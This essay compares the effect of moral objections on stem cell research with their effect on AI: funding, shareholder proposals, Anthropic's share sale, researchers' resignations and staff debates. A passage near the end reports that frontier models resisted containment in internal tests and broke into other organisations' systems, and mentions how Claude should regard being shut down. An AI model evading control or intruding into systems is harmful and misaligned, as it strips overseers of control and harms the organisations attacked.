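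Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead counted papers about the cells themselves. They found 1,847 published by 2010, and compared where the authors worked with the same information for other fields:

| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
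| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was as large as in the uncontroversial fields, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect after a brief early lag. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no lasting American decline. The early lag is hard to measure this way, because scientists published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years.

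The bottom row of the table shows a much larger gap. Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, most of which outlawed some of the research rather than just refusing to fund it, produced less than half the share expected from their work in other fields. This is some evidence that a legal ban reduces research far more than a funding limit does. But the countries with strict laws may also have had fewer scientists who wanted to do the work, since the same moral views could have influenced both legislators and biologists.

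*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) helps explain why the studies disagree. Moon and Cho divided 993 papers by subject. The American share of papers on deriving new stem cell lines, which Bush had refused to fund, fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on how the cells turn into other tissues rose from 25% to 31.6%. The policy therefore seems to have reduced the work it targeted while leaving the rest of the field to grow. However, the evidence about derivation is thin, because only 94 papers in the whole period dealt with it, and very few of those could have appeared before 2002.

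### Fear of the next rule

Scientists plan projects that last for years, so they may avoid a subject if they think the government will change the rules halfway through. In August 2010, after a lawsuit whose plaintiffs included religious groups, a judge temporarily halted federal funding that Obama had allowed for embryonic stem cell research. Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists about the dispute for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 of the 370 scientists said they were delaying plans for embryonic work, 34 said they were shifting away from it, and 44 said uncertainty was impeding further research.

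*Policy Uncertainty, Ethical Controversy and Emerging Technologies* (Levine, 2013) reports that uncertainty about federal policy also disrupted the work of scientists who used only less controversial stem cells, not embryos. Scientists in states that funded stem cell research were much less likely to say that this uncertainty was affecting their plans. There was no discernible difference in states that had only declared the research legal.

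These are scientists' own accounts, and scientists harmed by the dispute may have been more likely to respond. States that paid for research may also have had richer universities, which could protect their staff even without state money. But state money made the most difference to people working with human embryonic stem cells, as one would expect if fear of losing federal grants was a cause.

Ending a restriction does not immediately undo its effects. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick report in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* that laboratories kept using the old stem cell lines after Obama's change. Switching lines would have made it hard to compare new results with years of earlier ones.

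### Rewording and dropping projects

Scientists may also change their work because politicians have criticised it, even if they lose no money. The best evidence comes from a dispute over research on sexual behaviour and drug use, much of it related to HIV. In July 2003 Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five NIH grants, and the House rejected his amendment by two votes. A few months later, a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost one.

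The sociologist Joanna Kempner had already studied such pressures. In *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), she and two colleagues described how animal rights activists had dissuaded some scientists from using certain animals in experiments. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants were under attack and then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied:

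- 51% had removed controversial words, such as "gay" or "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of later proposals.
- 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and another 7% had redesigned studies to make them less controversial.
- Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy. Two took posts with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

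Rewording a proposal often made little difference to the research. One scientist said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". But rewording made the research harder for the public to find, and it prevented Kempner from using keywords to check whether the NIH was funding fewer such studies. Dropping a study is a real loss, although some researchers who did so may have had other reasons. About 10% of respondents said the attack had made them more determined to finish their work and publicise it.

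Kempner's study is good evidence that self-censorship happened but poor evidence of how common it is. She asked people to remember decisions from two or three years earlier, had no comparison group, and says that her study cannot prove the controversy caused the changes. The half who did not reply may have differed from those who did. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone would subpoena their answers, while eight were eager to talk. Her subjects had already won NIH grants, so she could not count students who avoided the field altogether.

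*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a more recent survey with 470 responses, found that tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured professors, which suggests that job security offers little protection. The survey was about expressing controversial conclusions rather than choosing research topics, so it supports Kempner's findings only indirectly.

### Leaving for another state or country

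Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, moved from San Francisco to Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. Newspapers treated him as the first of many, but one departure was not enough to tell whether others would follow.

In the autumn of 2005, Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and research institutes and received 365 usable replies. He compared the respondents with 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among laboratory heads, 34% of stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others.

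Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) reports that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to have received at least one job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 34% of stem cell scientists' offers were for jobs in California, compared with 11% of other scientists' offers. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the paper at length.

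Scientists who receive job offers don't necessarily leave, and universities compete for people in any exciting new field. More of the stem cell scientists were also born outside the United States, which may have made foreign jobs easier to find and more attractive. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that scientists preferred countries with permissive policies, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

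A comparison between states deals with some of these problems. Levine asked scientists to rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely they were to leave. After accounting for general differences between states and between fields, he found that working in a state with restrictive laws raised stem cell scientists' ratings by 1.1 points. The field's popularity alone would not explain this, since it should have made stem cell scientists in permissive states just as likely to leave. But when he asked what would most influence a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research.

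The addresses on scientists' later papers show no clear exodus from the United States. Moves to California became more common after the state promised to fund the research. There is therefore fairly good evidence that policy affected where scientists wanted to work, but weak evidence that it drove many of them out of the country.

### Who replaced the money?

In November 2004 Californians voted by 59% to 41% for Proposition 71, which committed the state to spending about $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years, to be raised by selling bonds. Supporters promised new treatments and economic benefits, which a study they had commissioned put at $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, so the first grants, worth $12.1 million, did not go out until April 2006. A second round of $151.5 million followed that August, after the state treasury lent the programme $150 million.

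New Jersey had made the first state grants in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland also promised money. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research, according to Vakili and colleagues, while the NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 fiscal year. In *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted*, supporters of the research pointed to Missouri, where legislators had spent five years trying to make it a crime. In 2006 the state's voters amended their constitution to protect it.

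Vakili and colleagues found that states with and without such funding had similar publication trends until about 2007. After that, output rose in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. This earlier similarity makes it more likely that the money caused the difference, although states with strong laboratories had more reason to fund them. California eventually produced 30% of American papers on the cells.

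Private money explains the recovery in American research that began in 2004 better than state grants do, because hardly any state grants had arrived by then. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money roughly matched federal funding in the years after 2001, though they had no precise figures. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues also found that the 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. A rich university could replace the missing federal grants, but a scientist at a poorer one might have had to change subjects.

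American scientists could also work with foreigners who had public money and newer cell lines. Almost 30% of American papers on the cells had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that these partnerships helped Americans get around the restrictions at home. But the flexible countries produced almost five times as many of the papers as the constrained ones, so Americans who chose partners regardless of policy would have shown much the same pattern. Furman and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that papers by international teams fell below the expected level only in 2001, while papers by all-American teams declined more.

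Replacement funding weakened the objectors politically. The NIH can attach conditions to the research it funds, but Levine (2007) argues that Bush's limit cut the agency off from the leading edge of the field and greatly reduced its influence over policy. States that disagreed with the president then wrote their own rules, and some paid for the research he had refused to support.

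## Have the objections changed where AI money goes?

President Bush could hold back work on new stem cell lines by refusing to fund it, because American biologists depend heavily on federal grants. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, get their money from customers, investors and richer technology companies, so no legislature has to approve it.

Technology companies also spend far more on AI than American civilian agencies do. The analyst Dan Ives expects the biggest technology companies' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, much of it on data centres for AI (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). The agencies have recently spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research. If Congress withdrew all of that money, the frontier companies would hardly be affected, but universities would lose funding for independent research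 on AI, including its dangers.

Objectors therefore have to influence private investors. They can vote as shareholders, persuade funds to sell their shares, damage a company's reputation when it needs money, or make investors expect stricter laws.

### Religious shareholders

In the United States, someone who owns enough shares in a public company can usually put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting, and religious investors often do. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a coalition of more than 300 religious and other investors with over $4 trillion between them. Its members filed more than 400 proposals for the 2026 season. ICCR's preview of the season covered the energy that AI data centres use and the need for "strong guardrails", but not whether companies should build superintelligence.

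The table shows how three religious proposals about AI fared. The voting figures come from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), Global Sisters Report (2026) and Minette's *Insider Shares at Tech Companies Present Governance Risk* (2026).

| Company and year | Request | Religious filer | Votes in favour | Without insiders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
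| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well it checks whether customers use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary | Over 26% | Not reported |
| Palantir, 2026 | An assessment of how its products affect human rights | Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace | 13% | 56% |
| Meta, 2026 | An explanation of how it will meet its climate targets as AI uses more energy | Adrian Dominican Sisters, as co-filers | 6.9% | 22.3% |

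The last column shows how much power founders have. Mark Zuckerberg owns 14% of Meta, but his shares carry ten votes each and give him nearly 60% of the vote, so no proposal can pass without his support. The founders of Palantir, which sells AI tools to governments, hold 49.99% of its votes. Even a majority vote would not have bound either company. Sister Susan Francois, whose congregation led the Palantir proposal, told Global Sisters Report that a board could ignore a unanimous vote. She still files proposals to raise moral questions in the boardroom.

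None of the three proposals asked a company to stop developing more capable AI, so a shareholder who wanted Meta to build superintelligence as soon as possible could still vote for all of them. The Microsoft proposal won enough support for the sisters to file it again, backed by 55 other shareholders and more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million. The vote is due on 8 December 2026. At the previous meeting, shareholders rejected all six investor proposals (The National, 2025).

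Conservative Christian investors have their own complaints about AI. In June 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, defeated three proposals on AI risks, including one from the Christian firm Inspire Investing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). Another proposal asked Alphabet to report on whether its AI was biased against religious or political views. It won 0.46% of the vote, according to *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI.

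Average support for AI shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), which counts both religious and secular filers. The latest fall may not reflect a change in investors' opinions, because proposals that came back in 2026 mostly did about as well as before. Support for a request that Amazon report on AI and its emissions fell from 20.1% to 18.4%, while support for a proposal at Meta about the data used to train AI rose from 9.9% to 10.2%. New, unpopular proposals help explain the lower average, such as one for a workers' council on AI at Amazon, which won 0.001%.

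Investors may also find it harder to get their proposals voted on. In the 2026 season the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven that season, and none came to a vote, whereas four of the twelve it tried to exclude in 2025 did. A proposal from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies never reached Amazon's shareholders. The SEC is now moving to end federal oversight of such votes, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

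### Selling the shares

Selling shares takes no money from the company, because somebody else buys them. It hurts the company only if so many investors refuse to own the shares that the price falls, which makes raising new money more expensive. The seller also gives up the right to file shareholder proposals and vote on them.

In November 2026 the American Catholic bishops voted to divest from private prisons and passed guidelines on investing in AI (Hertzler-McCain, 2026, *Catholic bishops vote to divest from private prisons*). Bishop Oscar Cantú spoke of significant anxiety about AI among Catholics and his fellow bishops. The bishops' conference uses the guidelines for its own investments and shares them with dioceses and religious communities (Christian, 2026, *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*). But even if every Catholic institution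 sold its shares in an AI company, plenty of other investors would buy them.

Some funds that advertise themselves as Catholic invest in military AI firms, although Leo XIV has warned against letting machines decide on the use of force. In the opinion article *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms*, Pan (2026) counts at least six such funds that own shares in Palantir, which advertises software with an "AI-powered kill chain".

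Acting on one moral objection can even move money into a company that is the target of another. Francois's congregation acquired its Palantir shares when it sold its fossil fuel investments and moved the money into finance and technology. It did not buy the shares in order to protest.

Some very large investors would rather put pressure on a company than sell their shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, was backing a proposal for closer oversight of Google's AI contracts with governments. The investors behind the proposal did not expect it to pass but hoped the pressure would make Alphabet review its practices.

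### A warning before a share sale

Refusing to buy matters more when a company sells new shares, because the buyers' money then goes to the company. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted solely to AI to sell shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

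*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's announcement also said Anthropic had dropped commitments to pause on its own and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories include Max Tegmark, who wants superintelligence prohibited, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so they can't all have been objecting to superintelligence itself.

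Anthropic's IPO was the largest in history, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share and passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, up 17%, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

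This shows that the statement did not stop investors from buying, but it is a poor test of whether reputation matters. Large investors normally place their orders before trading begins, so most had probably decided before they could read the statement. The price might also have risen further without the statement.

The statement may even have given investors a reason to buy, since the centre said that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to them as a core advantage. An investor who believed that Anthropic might build it first could expect enormous profits, and refusing to buy shares would do little to protect that investor from a danger everyone shares. An appeal to self-interest therefore works badly here. An appeal to conscience could still persuade some investors not to buy, but others would readily buy in their place.

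### Falling share prices

Investors also sell when they expect new laws or slower growth. On 14 September 2026, technology shares fell around the world after AI executives called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 0.6%, while the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron fell 3.4% and 5.3% respectively. Of the year's falls, this one has the clearest link to safety warnings, but investors had a commercial worry, that spending on AI might not last. The Nasdaq reached a record three weeks later, on 6 October.

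Share prices fell much further that autumn, for other reasons. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), a summary of a BBC article, reports that the Nasdaq lost more than 3.5% on 30 October as investors worried about the cost of AI and whether it would pay off. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion.

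The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report, gives several causes for the November fall. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. They also worried about higher interest rates, smaller companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres, and the returns on this spending. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk.

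If those pauses happen, public opposition will have reduced investment in AI, at least in the United States. But the investors in the Reuters report expected people to object to data centres near their homes that strained power and water supplies. Their complaint is partly moral, since residents can reasonably ask why they should put up with the effects of a project they never agreed to. But they are not objecting to superintelligence, and a company could address their complaint by paying for its own power plant or building elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States.

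Share prices can also fall without investment falling. After the November fall, Ives still expected spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, although he thought its growth would peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029.

None of these events led to a measurable drop in AI investment that can be traced to moral objections. For stem cells, researchers were able to compare a restricted field with a similar one that hardly anyone opposed. A comparable study of AI might compare the cost of raising money for companies that say they are building superintelligence with the cost for equally risky companies that make narrow AI. The superintelligence companies should pay more if many investors are refusing on principle, but Anthropic's record sale gives little reason to expect that they do.

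### Money for the objectors

Objectors also spend money to change people's minds. The Future of Life Institute is running a campaign called "Protect What's Human", which began with national television and other advertising in the United States. The institute hopes to build a "pro-human movement" for regulation that keeps AI safe and under human control.

The institute also pays for religious work on AI, including courses for Christian and Muslim congregations that AI and Faith runs with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The two groups chose evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle for the first stage. Other grants from the institute support a project to inform Reform rabbis about AI and a curriculum at Wheaton College, an evangelical college, on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. A Latter-day Saint project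 received $174,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). Anthropic raised more than 400,000 times that amount in its share sale.

Small grants can still influence religious groups that have little money of their own for studying AI, which supports the charge that outside funders steer religious opinion. Even if everyone involved is honest, an institute that campaigns for a prohibition can choose projects that give sympathetic believers a larger audience than believers who welcome AI or have no strong view. One of its grants went to a network of about 350 churches that "will establish key red lines for AI", so the recipients had decided that there should be red lines before they began. A politician who later heard from those churches might not realize that their campaign had outside funding.

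The best answer is that believers had reached their own views first. Southern Baptists published their principles on AI in 2019, six years before IST announced the courses. The Future of Life Institute has also published religious views that are hopeful about AI, including a Hindu essay that expects AI to help "advance spiritual evolution". The institute says it aims to help religious groups voice their own hopes and concerns, which it considers largely absent from discussions of AI strategy. It has not always got the conclusion it wants, since Leo XIV did not call for a ban on superintelligence at the Vatican conference it helped to organise.

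The courses also have some independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) names thirteen outside experts in computer science, philosophy, theology and public policy who advise the project.

These answers make it unlikely that the Future of Life Institute is paying to change religious doctrine. They are less convincing on whether its money changes religious groups' priorities, because a congregation that spends five sessions on AI will probably worry about it more than one that spends them on poverty, whatever the course concludes. Technology companies can influence religious opinion in the same way, as Gloo does when it pays for research on how churches use AI. Disclosure helps in both cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*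 (2025) names the Future of Life Institute, but someone taking the course at a mosque may never see that announcement or learn who paid unless the teacher mentions it.

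## Have the objections changed who works on AI and how the companies behave?

Investors have given frontier AI companies plenty of money, but the companies also depend on the few people who know how to train the most capable models. Some of those people think their work could kill everyone. They can turn down a job, quit, stay and work on safety, or organise with colleagues to change what their employer does.

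### Two protests in 2018

AI researchers first tested their power in disputes about weapons. In 2017 the American defence department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen people later resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

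The protest got Google out of Maven, but other contractors, including Palantir, did the work instead, and the military went on to use the system widely. This outcome satisfied people who did not want to take part themselves, but not those who wanted nobody to do the work. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles.

Also in April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers from around the world announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They refused to visit KAIST or work with its staff until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He publicly gave that assurance, and they called off the boycott within days. The centre stayed open, and KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott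 may not have stopped any research.

Google and KAIST could agree to these demands without giving up much, but a company that exists to build superintelligence cannot stop building it without abandoning its main purpose.

### Turning down the job

People who decline a job are hard to count because they rarely tell anyone but the recruiter. The frontier AI companies do not publish how many candidates turn them down or why.

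Facebook's experience suggests that a company's reputation can affect recruiting. CNBC reported in 2019 that, by former recruiters' estimates, the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55% after a scandal over the misuse of personal data. Facebook said the figures were wrong, and it still added thousands of employees that year.

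For superintelligence, the evidence is anecdotal. A survey could ask computer science students which employers they would refuse to work for, but it would need to follow them until they had real offers, because a hypothetical salary is easier to refuse. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A shortage of skilled researchers would be enough to explain these packages, although employers sometimes also have to pay more for work that people find objectionable.

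### Leaving

Several prominent people have left AI companies over safety. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later amid disputes over how much priority to give safety, according to Fortune (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that the others had given up individually, without coordinating. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", though Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving.

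Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher of 27, caused more public alarm than any of them. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on social media that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither was acting responsibly.

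Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he therefore has nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes him more believable, although he still has a stake in OpenAI. He also says he never saw Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His complaint is a prediction, by someone who knew the work well, about what the pressure to race would lead the company to do, rather than evidence of misconduct.

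Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

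In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the resignation drew so much attention because of its timing. Researchers had been quitting with similar warnings for years, but by September the hack of Hugging Face and a series of mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. If so, the next resignation may get much less attention.

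In October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the Chinese business news site Huxiu (2026) summarises. The eight left in different years, some because they feared losing control of AI, some because they objected to military work, and others because they thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, but they later lost trust in the people running the companies. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said its leaders were good at listening to concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. When he left, the company told him he would lose his vested shares unless he signed an agreement not to criticise it. He refused to sign, but kept the shares in the end.

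Magazine interviews with eight people who left and agreed to talk cannot show how common their views are. Researchers also change jobs for ordinary reasons. In January 2026, several important employees of the start-up Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presents these moves as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent.

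The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Worried researchers may have preferred Anthropic for its more cautious reputation, but the company was also growing fast, and employees could expect their shares to become more valuable. A study like Levine's of stem cell scientists could compare frontier AI researchers with equally well-paid programmers elsewhere.

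### Staying

Most worried employees have evidently stayed, since many still work at the companies. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

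Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they do not show what share of the staff agrees, and people with serious doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of all employees would be much better evidence.

The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by criminals, but not from a model that escaped, and the company could still use the model to build a more powerful one. Anthropic made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies had reasons other than the objections to make these changes, because their models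 had broken into other organisations' systems.

Staying at an AI company can also be a way of coping. Coxon told New York Magazine that people there feel less powerless because they can at least watch the next model being trained. A researcher could easily mistake watching for influence. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model launches, wrote in The Atlantic in October that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time to consider fundamental changes.

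### Organising from inside

Employees have more power when they act together. Many signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives. An OpenAI investor told her that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

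It is hard to know how much credit the researchers deserve. OpenAI says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a public backlash and, once they saw some regulation as inevitable, tried to shape it in their favour. A company in that position might have backed the same bills without pressure from staff. Brockman's donation is a better example of the researchers' influence, because they had objected to that particular group.

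OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Even if the accusation was fair, the firings may have made other employees more careful about what they say.

Many technology workers have much less power than these researchers. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that their leverage has eroded in recent years, especially because of AI. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Axios' *We've been warned* (2026). Programmers therefore have little leverage when they threaten to stop writing code. The elite researchers still supply ideas and judgement, but OpenAI's chief scientist hopes to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. If he succeeds, they will lose much of their leverage at the time they most want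 to use it.

### If I leave, will someone worse take my place?

One objection to quitting over worries about superintelligence is that someone less worried will take the job. Suppose 40 people on a team of 100 are worried, and ten of them leave. The company hires ten equally skilled replacements, only two of whom are worried. The work continues at the same pace, but the number of worried people on the team falls from 40 to 32. The departures make the team less cautious unless all ten replacements are worried too.

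If the company can't find equally good replacements for people who resign, its work slows by the difference in what they would have accomplished. That difference could be large for the few people who can command hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. But resignations slow the industry as a whole only if the people who resign also leave the field. Coxon took his skills to a competitor when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, and didn't leave the industry until he resigned in September.

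| Who leaves | Who replaces them | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with rare skills, who quits the field | Nobody as good | Slower work |
| Someone with rare skills, who joins a rival | Nobody as good | Slower at one company, faster at the other |
| Someone with common skills | Someone less worried | Same pace, less caution |
| Someone with common skills | Someone equally worried | Almost none |
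| A safety researcher | Nobody | Less checking, and perhaps no delay |

A less cautious team matters only if worried employees influence what the company does. If Kokotajlo is right that OpenAI's leaders listened politely and changed nothing, his departure did very little harm. But replacing the researchers Curi describes with people who did not care would be a serious loss if those researchers did change OpenAI's policies. The same person could therefore reasonably have left in 2024 and stayed in 2026.

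Whether a researcher can justify staying at an AI company also depends on the work she does. A researcher who makes models more capable contributes directly to the danger she fears, so she needs a lot of influence to justify staying. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has a better case, provided the company acts on the results. If it uses them mainly to reassure customers, she may be helping it develop AI faster.

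The objection also leaves out the effect of speaking out. Anthropic could presumably replace four months of Coxon's work, but his resignation post had more than 115 million views. Hubinger and Marks gave much the same warning without resigning, though people may ask why an employee who gives that warning still takes a salary from the company.

For someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself, the likelihood that someone else would take their job is not a good reason to stay. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions because she thinks it would be wrong for her to do so does not change her mind because the prison can find another doctor. But most of the researchers who have publicly resigned object to the risk, so the effects of leaving should matter to them.

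Companies use the same argument about themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company reasoned that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. This may well be true, since its customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google. But a company that competes also makes its rivals hurry. And if every company thinks its rivals are less responsible, they can all use this argument to justify carrying on.

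Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York Magazine that Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Kokotajlo described the general pattern as a moral debt, in which a company gains power by doing something it admits is dangerous and promises to use that power for good later. The promise would be more convincing if the company said in advance what would make it stop, as Anthropic roughly did in its original pledge.

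### Theologians at Anthropic

Anthropic was asking religious thinkers for advice while some of its employees were wondering whether to leave. In late March 2026, about 15 of these thinkers met Anthropic staff in San Francisco to discuss the moral character of Claude, the company's AI model. A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Mormons, Sikhs and Greek Orthodox Christians. The Christian participants discussed how Claude should respond to people who talk about harming themselves, and how it should regard being shut down. They also considered whether a chatbot could be a "child of God", according to Beliefnet (2026).

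Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who helped present *Magnifica Humanitas*, took part in these discussions. In his speech at the Vatican, he admitted that every frontier AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for outside critics to tell the companies when they were failing. Anthropic (2026) published the speech in full.

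Olah's speech was unusually frank for an executive, but when he said that religious leaders shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", he left out people who think it should not come at all. Leo had asked for the competitive race itself to end, and a critic who can only comment on how a company races can do little to end it.

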